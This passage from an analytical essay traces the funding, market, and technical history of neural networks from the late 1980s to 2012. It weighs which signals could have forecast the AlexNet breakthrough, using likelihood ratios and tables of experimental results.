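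DARPA meant this money to test whether neural networks deserved more funding. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* describes a plan to compare neural networks with Bayesian classifiers, statistical methods that pick the most probable category, on speed, accuracy and cost. Alspector and Dietterich write that early successes led to the full eight-year programme.

They don't say how much DARPA finally spent. If the agency had continued at its initial rate, it would have spent between $113 million and $186 million over eight years. It is unlikely to have spent the full $400 million. The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* puts the Defense Department's spending on all AI research at about $125 million a year from 1989 to 1994, so the original proposal would have taken about two-fifths of that.

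Even so, $14 million a year was a lot of new money for a field that had about 200 researchers in 1986. By 1989 most of the large US science agencies also had neural network programmes, as did the European Community and the West German government. Japanese companies and government laboratories had large projects of their own. A forecaster at the end of 1991 would have had to count the funding signal as present.

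### What customers bought in the 1990s

By 1993 businesses were using neural networks to detect fraud, predict share prices, assess insurance applicants and sort fruit, but the market was still small. The Commerce Department estimated vendors' revenue from neural networks at about $26 million that year. Split among just 100 vendors, that would be $260,000 each, enough to pay a few employees.

Organisations did most of the work in-house, for their own use. Including this work, the North American market for neural networks and fuzzy logic (a way of programming with degrees of truth, popular in washing machines and cameras) came to $150 million. The market for expert systems, whose own boom had collapsed several years earlier, was still $350 million. Someone using these figures to predict the future of AI would have picked expert systems, which used hand-written rules. But the department expected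 neural networks to grow fast over the next decade and perhaps overtake expert systems, which was a reasonable forecast about the business software of the time.

Europe had a market of similar size. In *Stimulation Initiative for European Neural Applications (SIENA)*, Kappen, Wiegerinck and colleagues identified about 175 suppliers and valued the market at 110 to 140 million ECU at the end of 1995 (the ECU, the euro's predecessor, was then worth about $1.30). They expected the market to grow 25% to 30% a year. These figures are rough because the team reached fewer than a tenth of users and had to extrapolate from suppliers' turnover, estimated staff numbers and its own experience.

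Kappen's team described how such markets develop, which is more useful than the total. Large organisations rush to try a new technology, small companies form to serve them, and some of those companies soon disappear. Steadier demand then develops for the applications that work, often after a shake-out among suppliers. The team noted that the early rush tends to lead to "bizarre predictions of market size", because people extrapolate from the period of fastest growth. On this account, the 300 vendors of 1990 were evidence of a rush, and the size of the lasting market was still unknown.

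Some applications worked very well. In the Office of Naval Research's *Science to Applications* (1995), the neuroscience manager Joel Davis wrote that most commercial systems for reading printed or written characters used neural networks, usually alongside older methods. The same issue describes a network that had learned the normal vibrations of a helicopter gearbox. It flagged a problem in a Marine Corps helicopter just after a major exercise, and engineers who took the gearbox apart found three possibly serious faults. Yet Davis conceded that neural networks had "not yet revolutionized" intelligent computing, and suggested the field was still in early adolescence.

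The best-known product, Bell Labs' cheque reader, went into commercial use just as AT&T was splitting itself into three companies. The split put the researchers and the business that sold the machines in different companies, and LeCun's group moved on to other work, though the machines continued to read cheques. A forecaster who saw the group break up might have concluded that the technology had failed, but the group broke up because of the corporate reorganisation.

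HNC did much better than most of the start-ups of the 1980s. It moved from circuit boards to Falcon, a system introduced in 1992 that scored card payments for signs of fraud. HNC went public in 1995, and the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac bought it in 2002 for about $800 million in shares. Nestor worked with Intel on a neural chip, later turned to traffic cameras, and went into receivership in 2009. Both outcomes are consistent with a technology that was useful in a few niches. HNC's success was weak evidence about vision, because card payment records are much tidier than photographs.

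Patents were a less encouraging sign than HNC's share sale. Aharonian (1994), in *Neural Network Patents*, listed 557 patents but concluded that hardly anyone was making much money from neural networks except by selling software. That fits the Commerce Department's figures, though someone compiling patents could not easily see how much a bank saved on fraud.

Research money was getting tighter by then, though agencies still had some interest. In May 1994, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory brought sponsors, researchers and users together to plan another decade of work, with an emphasis on practical uses. But US defence cuts were pushing AI research towards short-term projects, and the Chief of Naval Research complained that the Navy had "taken a lot of hits" for supporting basic research on neural networks. DARPA's eight-year programme ended around 1996, and Alspector and Dietterich describe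 "a bit of a downturn" in funding afterwards.

### Small sums and a few students

The third rise began with much less money. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a programme on neural computation, led by Hinton, which brought Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and a small group of others together for regular meetings. By the usual accounts, its budget was at most about a million dollars a year. DARPA's first grants in 1989 had been at least 14 times as large, even at the slower rate and before adjusting for inflation.

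CIFAR's funding was small but probably had a disproportionate effect, because it kept researchers with few allies elsewhere in touch with each other. But small grants to unfashionable groups are common and most are not followed by a breakthrough, so nobody comparing research programmes in 2004 would have had a reason to single this one out.

DARPA returned to the subject with a programme called Deep Learning. Alspector and Dietterich date its start to 2009 and DARPA's *Deep Learning* page to 2010, probably because DARPA asked for proposals before it began paying for the work. Neither source gives a budget. The programme aimed to develop methods that could take in a large unlabelled dataset and then detect and classify objects automatically. This followed the thinking of the time about pretraining, whereas AlexNet relied on labelled images.

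The programme should not have made a forecaster much more confident of a breakthrough. DARPA had also backed neural networks in 1988, with more publicity, and no breakthrough came in the three years after 1991. An agency whose job is to fund risky new technology will back many projects that fail, so its support is fairly weak evidence that any one of them will succeed.

Companies became involved mainly through Hinton's students. Hinton began working with Microsoft's speech researchers in 2009, and his students George Dahl and Abdel-rahman Mohamed went there as interns. Mohamed later worked at IBM, and another student, Navdeep Jaitly, took the method to Google in 2011. The students knew the many small choices that made deep networks train properly, which a published paper could not fully convey. At each company they could test the method on the company's own recordings and compare it with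 a recogniser that its engineers had spent years improving.

The best-known placements at three of the world's largest technology companies were internships held by three students. A forecaster counting employees would have missed them, because IBM alone employed hundreds of thousands of people. Even a forecaster tracking every neural network job in the industry would have struggled to tell these internships from ordinary summer placements.

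In 2011 Google also started the neural network project later known as Google Brain, led by Jeff Dean, Greg Corrado and the Stanford professor Andrew Ng. This was a larger commitment than an internship because Dean was one of the company's most senior engineers and the project could use thousands of Google's processors. In June 2012 the team reported that a network trained on unlabelled stills from YouTube videos had developed a unit that responded to cats.

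The commitment was easier to see by the later cut-off date. Companies had begun to use deep networks in products for ordinary customers before AlexNet won any competition. In June 2012 Microsoft announced that a service for searching audio and video recordings was using deep networks, and in July Google released a version of its Android phone software whose voice recognition used one. Hinton, then 64, spent that summer at Google, officially as an intern.

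### The money that came too late to count

The famous deals all came after the contest. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever formed a company with no products, and Google won an auction for it in December 2012 with a $44 million bid. That was nearly $15 million a person and, without adjusting for inflation, more than the $33 million DARPA had set aside for its first round of research across the United States. Baidu, the Chinese search company, announced a deep learning institute in January 2013. Facebook hired LeCun to run a new AI laboratory in December 2013.

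These deals can't count as early signals of deep learning's success, though they are often listed as such, because the buyers already knew the ImageNet result. If anything, the auction is evidence that companies had not foreseen it. Krizhevsky and Sutskever were graduate students until the autumn of 2012, and any company that had expected AlexNet to win could have tried to hire them for an ordinary salary.

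Google, Microsoft and others knew before the contest that deep networks worked for speech. Their high bids in December suggest that the vision result considerably changed their estimate of deep networks, even though they were among the best-informed observers.

### Was it a bad sign to be popular?

Broad attention seems to have been stronger before the false dawn of the late 1980s than before the breakthrough. The earlier period had conferences of 2,000 people, dozens of start-ups and a proposal for $390 million. The years before 2012 had a few start-ups, such as DeepMind, founded in London in 2010, and a community small enough to meet in workshops.

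Some of this comparison is unfair to the later period. The 1987 Denver meeting grew into NeurIPS, which by 2011 was a leading conference for machine learning in general, so its attendance no longer measured interest in neural networks. Any list of neural network companies would also have missed some companies that used neural networks in 2011. Kappen and colleagues had pointed out that a separate market for a technology fades once people treat it as a standard tool, and HNC's networks had become part of Fair Isaac's ordinary software.

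Even so, the difference in excitement was real. The number of new companies measures excitement better than total use does, because starting one requires founders and investors to decide that the technology has a future. By that measure, the late 1980s were far ahead.

If broad attention was present in both false dawns and absent in 2011, its absence would have a likelihood ratio of 2.7, the highest possible. That would not justify a general rule that obscurity is a good sign.

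It would be a mistake to treat neglect as a sign that a method will succeed. Most neglected methods stay neglected, usually because they don't work very well, and a test built from three surges of interest includes none of them. Broad attention may do some slight harm if it draws in people who make careless promises, but there is no good reason to think that ignoring neural networks helped them work. The number of people or companies in the field should not have made a forecaster more or less optimistic.

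### Hiring after an internal trial

A product team that adopts a neural network risks more than a conference audience, or the lunchtime groups of 1987. It has to replace part of a working system whose faults it already knows, which takes months and may annoy customers. If the team tries a network on its own data and then hires people to build it into the product, it must think the gain is worth the work and the risk.

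The signal counts as present here if a large company had compared a neural network with its existing methods and then assigned or hired staff to turn it into a product. Microsoft and Google appear to have done this by the end of 2011, judging by the products that followed within about seven months. There is less evidence of hiring than of adoption, because neither company published how many people it had reassigned or recruited, and only a handful of names are known.

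This signal was also present in the 1990s, so it doesn't tell the two periods apart. AT&T's own researchers worked on several ways of reading digits, so the company could easily have compared its network with the alternatives before putting it into the cheque reader. That meets the definition for 1996 at least as clearly as Microsoft's work does for 2011.

Adoption of networks by several rival companies for the same job doesn't separate the periods either, because that test would have signaled a breakthrough in 1995. By then, according to the Office of Naval Research, most commercial character readers used neural classifiers. The networks handled one step inside a larger conventional system, as they also did when they entered speech recognition.

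AT&T's team was breaking up at the end of 1996, while Microsoft and Google were expanding their work at the end of 2011. This difference is some evidence, but AT&T's split had nothing to do with how well the network read cheques. If the company had stayed whole, its group might well have grown without any change in the prospects for recognising photographs.

A better argument for the later signal is that success in speech recognition was more likely than success in character recognition to extend to vision. But that argument rests on the speech results. The hiring adds only evidence that people with access to private data believed those results, and outsiders could see little of that hiring in 2011 because an intern's move is easy to overlook.

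Private trials could have given the companies' staff an advantage. A Google engineer who saw the speech tests in the summer of 2011 had evidence that other forecasters lacked for another year. But that engineer would still have needed another reason to expect success with photographs.

### Coding the money and the jobs

The late-1980s revival clearly meets the original definition. The 1990s revival probably doesn't, because public funding was falling and AT&T's group was breaking up, though the growth of the European market leaves some doubt. Google's new project and Microsoft's expanding work are enough for 2011 to meet the definition.

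| Measure | End of 1991 | End of 1996 | End of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad attention: dozens of new neural network companies in the previous five years | Present | Unclear | Probably absent |
| Product teams adding staff after their own trials | Unclear | Present | Present, but hard for outsiders to see |
| **Signal as defined** | **Present** | **Probably absent** | **Present** |

The signal as defined has a likelihood ratio of 1.3. Hiring by product teams also has a ratio of 1.3 if no company had reached that stage by 1991, and 0.9 if one had. Neither ratio should be multiplied by the ratio for speech, because Microsoft and Google expanded their teams in response to the speech results.

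## Were results still improving as networks grew?

A company that tested a neural network in 2011 learned how well the method worked then, but not how much better it could get. AlexNet had about a thousand times as many parameters as the document reader LeCun's group described in 1998, so the breakthrough depended on networks improving as they grew. In the earlier revivals, researchers had several reasons to expect that larger networks wouldn't perform better.

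### Why extra layers failed

Many early networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If its output is s, its slope is s × (1 − s). The slope peaks at 0.25 when s is 0.5 and is almost zero when s is close to 0 or 1.

Backpropagation multiplies a correction by this slope every time the correction passes back through a layer. Even at the steepest point, only a sixteenth of it remains after two layers and about a thousandth after five. After ten layers the remaining share is

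0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

or about one part in a million. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem.

The weights also multiply the correction at each layer, so in principle large weights could restore it, but they push many units towards the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is far below 0.25. The usual small starting weights shrank the correction further. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) analysed the common rule of drawing each weight at random between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. Under this rule, the weights alone shrink a typical correction to 58% of its size at every layer. Combined with the sigmoid's slope, this leaves about four billionths of the correction after ten layers.

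The layers nearest the input then hardly learn. Their weights stay close to their random starting values, so they pass a scrambled version of the image to the layers above. Cireşan and colleagues trace this explanation to Sepp Hochreiter's 1991 German student thesis, so it existed by the end of the late-1980s revival.

Glorot and Bengio trained networks with up to five hidden layers (the layers between the input and the output) to recognise computer-drawn triangles, parallelograms and ellipses, and tracked what happened inside them. In the networks that used tanh, an S-shaped function centred on zero, the error signal did shrink on its way back from the output, but at the start of training the corrections to the weights were about the same size in every layer. The correction for a weight is the error signal multiplied by the input that the weight receives. These inputs shrank from the first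 layer to the last, so the two effects cancelled.

Sigmoid networks had a worse problem. Early in training the lower layers only scramble the picture, so the error is smaller when their signal has little effect on the output, and training pushes the last hidden layer's outputs towards zero. Zero is the steepest part of the tanh curve but a flat end of the sigmoid, where almost no correction gets through. A network with four hidden layers stayed stuck until about the hundredth round of training, and one with five never recovered. It misclassified 83% of the pictures, hardly better than the 89% expected from guessing among the nine possible answers.

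### Why one hidden layer seemed enough

Most researchers stopped at one hidden layer, or two layers of weights. Yu and colleagues note that the early speech hybrids had one or two hidden layers. LeCun's convolutional networks were the main exception. Their filters had few weights, and training adjusted each weight using corrections from every position in the image.

The limit seemed harmless because of a theorem that several mathematicians proved in 1989. With enough units, a network with one hidden layer can match any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range of inputs. The theorem doesn't give the number of units needed, which is enormous for some functions, and it doesn't guarantee that backpropagation will find the right weights.

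A later result partly covered learning as well. Sarle, who maintained a well-known list of questions and answers about neural networks, cites a 1996 textbook for it. As the training data grows, a network with one hidden layer approaches the best possible classification accuracy if its number of hidden units grows at a suitable rate. The proof assumes a training method that Sarle calls "very tedious", and it gives no guarantee for any particular amount of data. Still, a researcher who knew these results could reasonably see extra layers as a lot of trouble for no clear benefit.

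Theory also discouraged making the single hidden layer very large. In the late 1980s Baum and Haussler, in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, derived bounds on how many training examples a network of a given size needs before its results on new examples can be trusted. Textbooks turned such bounds into a rule of thumb that the number of examples needed is the number of weights divided by the acceptable error rate, or ten examples per weight for 10% error. AlexNet had 50 weights per training image, so by this rule it needed about 500 times as many images as it had. But the bounds cover the worst case, and a network may need far fewer examples on a real task.

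The error bounds for support vector machines can depend on how wide a margin separates the categories instead of on how many numbers describe each example. A vision team could therefore describe an image with a hundred thousand numbers and still have a mathematical reason to expect good results, which nobody could offer for a neural network of similar size.

Researchers could have measured some of these limits at the time. In 1991 they could have printed the average correction in each layer of a small network and watched it shrink from layer to layer, which is essentially how Glorot and Bengio made their diagnosis. A few groups did check whether networks with too many weights really performed badly on new examples. But computers were too slow to test whether a network with eight layers and millions of weights would work.

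### Growing networks in the 1990s

Most evidence from the late 1980s about the effect of network size is theoretical. Versions of NETtalk with more hidden units did pronounce words better, but these were all tiny networks.

Researchers ran better experiments in the 1990s. By 1993, Cortes and her colleagues at Bell Labs had shown that a larger version of LeCun's digit reader overtook the smaller one once both had enough data. For *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?* (1996), Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi trained networks of various sizes on a task where they knew the lowest possible training error, and they limited the number of weight updates. Training never found the best solution, but oversized networks sometimes had lower error on both the training examples and new ones. In a face-recognition test, a network with many more parameters than training examples did better on new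 faces than smaller networks.

This result, which appeared in late 1996, contradicted the usual advice but doesn't seem to have changed many minds. Four years later, in *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles still called it "conventional wisdom" that networks with excess hidden units do poorly on new examples. They found that such networks did well if training stopped early enough.

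The most ambitious test came from speech recognition, after the cut-off date for the 1990s revival. Ellis (1998), in *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort*, a set of slides from a Berkeley laboratory, lists three networks with a single hidden layer:

| Hidden units | Hours of training speech | Training time | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 | 4 days | 38.6% |
| 4,000 | 74 | 7 days | 35.3% |
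| 8,000 | 142 | 21 days | 31.6% |

Errors fell by 9% when network size and training data first doubled, and by 10% when both doubled again. The largest network also had newer training labels, which may explain some of its improvement. Ellis and Morgan's 1999 study also concluded that, when training time is limited, the best network has about one weight for every 25 training examples.

Further doubling would have been impractical. In the official evaluation of November 1998, the joint system that included the Berkeley network had an error rate of 21.7% on one test set, compared with 13.8% for the system from LIMSI, a French laboratory. This comparison is harsher than the estimate by Robinson's group, which put its deficit at about 30%. If each doubling had cut errors by another 10%, four more would have brought the joint system to about 14%, but they would have required nearly 2,300 hours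 of transcribed speech, more than any public collection then contained. If each had also tripled the training time, as the last doubling did, the final network would have taken more than four and a half years to train.

### New ways to train deep networks

Between 2006 and 2011, researchers found three ways to make deep networks easier to train. The earliest, pretraining, kept the lower layers from scrambling the input, which stopped sigmoid networks from getting stuck during training.

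Glorot and Bengio proposed better starting weights in 2010. They chose the spread of the weights so that neither the signal going forward nor the error going back would shrink or grow on average. If a layer has n inputs and m outputs, the forward signal keeps its size when the variance of the weights is 1/n, and the error keeps its size when it is 1/m. They compromised on a variance of 2/(n + m). The table gives error rates for networks with five hidden layers.

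| Images | Sigmoid, usual weights | Tanh, usual weights | Tanh, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-drawn shapes | 82.6% | 27.2% | 15.6% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.2% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 57.3% | 55.9% | 52.9% |
| Tiny grey ImageNet pictures | 70.7% | 70.6% | 68.6% |

The new weights nearly halved the error on the drawn shapes but made little difference on photographs. In the last row, the networks still misclassified more than two-thirds of the pictures, even with only ten broad categories, such as birds and furniture. That result should have discouraged anyone who hoped that deep networks would soon win the ImageNet contest. However, the pictures were only 37 pixels wide, and the networks were fully connected, without the shared filters that suit images.

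The third change was to replace the S-shaped function with max(0, x), called a rectified linear unit. Its slope is 1 when its input is positive, so a correction can pass back through any number of active units without the function shrinking it. Units with negative inputs pass nothing back, but the correction can still reach earlier layers through the active units, as long as each layer has some.

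In *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Nair and Hinton (2010) tested rectified linear units on a version of the NORB toy photographs with cluttered backgrounds. With two hidden layers and no pretraining, the error was 17.6% for rectified units and 23.6% for sigmoid units. Pretraining lowered the sigmoid network's error to 18.8%, so changing one simple function reduced the error more than pretraining did. Combining the two gave the lowest error, 15.2%.

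A year later, Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, compared rectified networks with and without pretraining on four datasets, listed here in order of size to make the pattern easier to see.

| Dataset | Training images | Error with pretraining | Error without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 50,000 | 1.20% | 1.43% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 49.96% | 50.86% |
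| Toys (NORB) | 233,172 | 16.46% | 16.40% |
| Distorted characters (from NIST) | 81.9 million | 32.86% | 32.64% |

Pretraining helped a little on the two small datasets and not at all on the two large ones, NORB and the distorted characters. ImageNet's contest set, with 1.2 million labelled images, falls between those two in size. A careful reader in 2011 could therefore have predicted that a rectified network would not need pretraining on ImageNet. Glorot and colleagues concluded that such networks could reach their best performance without pretraining when they had plenty of labelled data. The researchers still expected it to help when most of the data was unlabelled.

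AlexNet used only the rectified units. It had no pretraining, and the Toronto team drew the starting weights from the same narrow bell curve in every layer instead of adjusting them to the layer's size. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) also found pretraining unnecessary. It describes the successful systems as quite similar to the older ones, but with more computing power, more data and better training tricks.

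### Growing networks in 2010 and 2011

The digit-reading experiment by Cireşan's group used neither pretraining nor rectified units. The group trained five fully connected networks of different sizes:

| Hidden layers | Weights | Error on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 0.35% |
| 9 (narrower layers) | 8.9 million | 0.44% |

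The error fell steadily over the first four networks, but only slightly, from 49 misread digits out of 10,000 test digits for the smallest network to 35 for the best. The nine-layer network did worse than the four-layer one despite having more weights. Depth and width also grew together in the first four, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

It is perhaps more informative that a network with nine hidden layers trained at all. The group used a stretched tanh from LeCun's work in the 1990s, with a slope of 1.14 at its centre, and drew starting weights between −0.05 and 0.05. For a layer with 1,000 inputs, these choices multiply a typical correction by about 1.04 at the start of training, compared with 0.14 for a sigmoid layer with the usual weights, so they almost eliminated the vanishing gradient. The function was at least 12 years old by then, so a researcher in the late 1990s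 could have set up the same network but not trained it in a reasonable time.

In 2011, Seide and colleagues at Microsoft ran speech recognition experiments on Switchboard that separated the effect of depth from that of width. They added hidden layers of 2,048 units one or two at a time, and trained networks with a single very wide layer as a control.

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Word error rate |
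|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 24.2% |
| 2 | 2,048 | 20.4% |
| 3 | 2,048 | 18.4% |
| 4 | 2,048 | 17.8% |
| 5 | 2,048 | 17.2% |
| 7 | 2,048 | 17.1% |
| 1 (same number of weights as the seven-layer network) | 4,634 | 22.4% |
| 1 (about 3.5 times as many weights) | 16,000 | 22.1% |

Two networks with 45 million weights each were trained on the same speech, and the one with seven layers made 24% fewer errors than the one with a single wide layer. Making the single layer more than three times as wide lowered its error rate by only 0.3 percentage points. This is the best experiment on network size from before 2012, because it tested the belief that one hidden layer is enough, since in theory the wide network could represent anything the deep one could.

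It also suggests why the Berkeley experiments of the late 1990s had led to no breakthrough. Ellis and Morgan had widened a single hidden layer and found diminishing returns for the largest systems. Microsoft's group also found diminishing returns from widening one layer, but much larger gains from stacking several. Its network had about 2.5 training frames per weight, a tenth of the ratio Ellis and Morgan had recommended, so by their rule it would have been far too large.

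However, the gains from adding layers had almost stopped by seven. The group tried up to 11 hidden layers but used seven for its main results. A forecaster could have concluded that deep networks had already made most of the improvement they could in speech recognition.

### The case for growing shallow systems

Results on photographs were harder to interpret, because systems without deep networks also improved as they grew. *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Lee and Ng, 2011) compared several ways of learning one layer of features from unlabelled photographs. The best was k-means, a standard method that was also among the simplest. It sorted patches of 6 by 6 pixels into groups of similar patches and recorded a typical patch for each group. The system then described each new patch by how much closer than average it was to each typical patch,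 with a zero for any typical patch that was further away than average. It added up these numbers over each quarter of the image and passed the totals to a support vector machine.

Every method Coates and colleagues tested generally did better as the number of features rose from 100 to 1,600. On CIFAR-10, K-means had an error rate of 22.1% with 1,600 features and 20.4% with 4,000. The best published result had been 21.1%, from a two-layer convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, who later built AlexNet. An earlier three-layer network had an error rate of 29.0%. Coates and colleagues concluded that the number of features could matter as much as the method of learning them or the number of layers.

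Some people who followed the field took this as evidence against deep networks. The blog post *NIPS 2010* (2010) called the work "The Deep Learning Killer" and said deep methods had failed an overdue test. Honglak Lee, one of the three researchers, agreed that the results were a blow and said deep learning should move to larger images and more complicated datasets. A reader replied that success with one layer didn't show that more layers couldn't do better.

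Lee's advice was right, and AlexNet followed it less than two years later. But in December 2010 it could easily have sounded like an excuse, since supporters of a method that loses on one test often say it would do better on a harder one. Nair and Hinton's results were more encouraging. They tried first layers of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 units and second layers of 1,000 and 2,000, and found that "using more units always gave better classification results". They suspected that still larger networks would do better. Even so, their best error of 15.2% was about twice the 7.2% that an earlier convolutional network had achieved on the same toys at higher resolution.

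By the end of 2011 a forecaster could be fairly confident that larger systems would recognise photographs better, but not that these would be deep networks, because the winners of the first two ImageNet contests were also using very long lists of features.

### How much weight can this signal bear?

Researchers ran few experiments on network size in any period, and the published ones are probably a biased sample. A group whose larger network does no better may assume it made a mistake and try something else instead of reporting the result. This bias should affect all three cases, so it makes the signal less reliable without clearly favouring 2011.

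Ellis and Morgan's 1999 study is a more serious difficulty. It showed networks improving with size and data on a hard, realistic task, yet no breakthrough followed for over a decade. If 1999 counted as a third false dawn, and the signal was present then and in 1996 but not in 1991, Laplace's rule would give a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. Interest in neural networks did not surge in 1999, so it is not really a separate case. But the study is a reminder that the rate of improvement and the resources needed for each further step matter too.

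Hindsight probably affects this signal more than most. Larger networks have kept performing better since 2012, so anyone looking back will search for early signs of that trend and notice Nair and Hinton's 2010 remark about using more units. The remark was a brief comment on how they had chosen the size of their network.

The depth comparison is less open to this objection because researchers who worked on deep networks had identified depth as important before Microsoft measured its effect. They had argued for years that several layers could represent complicated patterns more efficiently than one.

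| Measure | End of 1991 | End of 1996 | End of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger networks did better on a standard test, up to the largest size tried | Unclear | Probably present | Present |
| Adding layers beat widening one layer, with the same number of weights | Probably absent | Probably absent | Present in speech, unclear in vision |
| **Signal as defined** | **Unclear** | **Probably present** | **Present** |

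The coding for 1996 is based on the Bell Labs digit readers, which came in only two sizes, so nobody could have seen the improvement level off. The signal's likelihood ratio is 1.3 if it was absent in 1991, or 0.9 if NETtalk is enough to count it as present that year.

The depth comparison has a ratio of 2.7, but it comes from the same Microsoft network that produced the large gain in speech recognition. A forecaster who had already raised the estimate because of that gain should have raised it only slightly more on learning that the extra layers were responsible.

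## What would all the signals together have said at the end of 2011?

All six signals were present at the end of 2011. Neither false dawn had all six, though 1996 came fairly close. "Partial" in the table means the evidence is mixed or too thin to settle the question.

| Signal | End of 1991 | End of 1996 | End of 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing price-performance | Partial: neural chips on sale, gain unknown | Partial: ordinary processors improving unusually fast | Present: training had moved to graphics cards |
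| Dataset growth | Partial: earlier sizes uncertain | Partial: big handwriting and speech sets, earlier sizes uncertain | Present: ImageNet |
| Wins in other fields | Partial: speech hybrids had only begun to work | Present: backgammon, probably speech | Present: Microsoft's speech results |
| Competition results | Absent: no known win | Present: digits, laser pulses | Present: traffic signs |
| Hiring and funding | Present: start-ups, DARPA's programme | Absent: funding falling, AT&T's group breaking up | Present: Google and Microsoft |
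| Improvement with size | Partial: only tiny networks | Present: Bell Labs digit readers, in two sizes | Present: Microsoft's deeper networks |

2011 gets a perfect score partly because of how the signals were chosen. People usually attribute AlexNet's success to cheap computing, big datasets and promising early results, so a list built from those explanations is bound to fit 2011. A pessimist in December 2011 could instead have listed the shrinking ImageNet contest, the decline in CUDA downloads and the shortage of new neural network companies.

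### A combined forecast

The outcome to forecast is again that neural networks lead the main vision benchmark and take over another field within three years. The calculation starts with a guess of 10%, because most methods with a small group of enthusiasts never take over a field, let alone in three years.

The signals overlap too much for multiplying six separate ratios, since the Swiss laboratory IDSIA trained its winning networks on graphics cards, and the speech results led Microsoft and Google to expand their teams. It is safer to sort the signals into three groups and give each group one ratio:

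- **Hardware:** computing price-performance and competition results.
- **Data:** dataset growth.
- **Speech:** wins in other fields, hiring and funding, and improvement with size, because the best evidence on size came from Microsoft's speech network.

Laplace's rule gives a ratio of 4/3 to a signal that was present in 2011 and in one of the two false dawns. Using that for each group,

new odds = 1/9 × 4/3 × 4/3 × 4/3 ≈ 0.26

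which is a probability of 21%. Even this probably counts some evidence twice, since Microsoft also trained its speech networks on graphics cards. Merging hardware and speech into one group lowers the forecast to 16%, while treating all six signals as independent raises it to 38%.

The same calculation for the end of 1996 gives 16%, if the partial evidence on data is treated as neutral. For 1991 it gives roughly 10%. A forecaster using these signals would have been almost as hopeful in 1996, when no breakthrough was coming, as in 2011.

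The forecasts differ more if the speech group has to pass the stricter test, a cut in errors of at least 10% on a large public speech task. Passing it has a ratio of 8/3, which raises the 2011 forecast to 35%. Failing it has a ratio of 4/9, which lowers the 1991 and 1996 forecasts to 5% and 6%. But the ratios come from these same three cases, so the separation was guaranteed and is no evidence that the test would work on a fourth.

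### Taking AlexNet out of the calculation

The 21% also depends partly on hindsight. Its ratios are based on estimates of how often breakthroughs have each signal, and those estimates count 2011 as a known breakthrough, which nobody could have done at the time.

A forecaster at the time could count two false dawns but no breakthrough. With no breakthroughs to count, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/2 that a breakthrough would have the signal. The ratio is then 2 for a signal absent from both false dawns, 1 for a signal present in one, and 2/3 for a signal present in both. All three groups now have a ratio of 1, so the forecast stays at 10%.

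| Version of the forecast | Counting AlexNet as a known breakthrough | Counting only the false dawns |
|---|---|---|
| Signals as defined | 21% | 10% |
| Stricter speech test | 35% | 18% |
| Data growth present in both false dawns | 15% | 7% |
| Data growth absent from both false dawns | 35% | 18% |
| 1 September 2012, signals as defined | 21% | 10% |
| 1 September 2012, stricter speech and contest tests | 51% | 31% |
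| Stricter outcome, starting from 5% | 11% | 5% |

The two rows on data growth show that the forecast is fragile, since uncertainty about the sizes of the early datasets is enough to move it between 15% and 35%.

The stricter outcome adds a third condition, that neural networks become the main method in vision as well as leading its benchmark. All three cases have the same result under this definition, so the ratios don't change. The starting probability must be lower because the outcome requires more, and halving it to 5% is another guess. Using the stricter speech test would raise the final probability from 11% to 20%, but the lower figure is fairer because large gains in speech are weaker evidence about vision than about speech.

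The right-hand column is the more defensible one, but it may be too pessimistic. The 1/2 in it represents complete ignorance, and a forecaster could have argued for a different number. Someone convinced that a breakthrough would require both much cheaper training and much larger datasets would expect to see those two signals before every breakthrough. Each signal's ratio would then be 2, and the forecast would be 31%. A good reason to think that neural networks had lacked computing power and data was therefore more useful to a forecaster than any count of past episodes.

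### The last eight months

Moving the cut-off to 1 September 2012 changes nothing under the original definitions, because all six signals were already present. The 51% in the table combines the later cut-off with the stricter contest test, which requires one design to win contests on clearly different kinds of image. That test relies too much on hindsight, so 51% is too high.

The most relevant news of those months meets none of the six definitions. *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a June 2012 blog post by a Google engineer, describes a neural network the company trained on 16,000 processor cores. The network named the right category for 15.8% of test images from a version of ImageNet with 20,000 categories. This was a 70% relative improvement over the previous best, which must have been about 9.3%.

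A neural network had beaten other methods on ImageNet photographs three months before AlexNet did. The result came from vision research outside any contest, so it counts neither as a contest win nor as a win in another field, and a forecaster who followed the definitions strictly would have ignored it. Some caution was reasonable, because the network still got 84% of the images wrong and few laboratories had 16,000 cores to check the result. Even so, it deserved more weight than another win on traffic signs.

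### False alarms from rival methods

Other methods besides neural networks were also promising in 2011. If the signals also pointed to methods that did not become dominant, they were partly measuring how well computer vision as a whole was doing.

Three rivals are worth checking. Support vector machines were behind the first two ImageNet winners. Part-based detectors, which look for an object's outline and its movable parts, were strong in the PASCAL VOC contest. The third, sparse coding, describes a patch of image as a mixture of a few entries from a learned catalogue. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning and Deep Learning*, a review posted that June, give the usual formula. If x is the patch, W the catalogue and h the list of amounts to use of each entry, the method chooses the h that minimises

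‖x − Wh‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in h)

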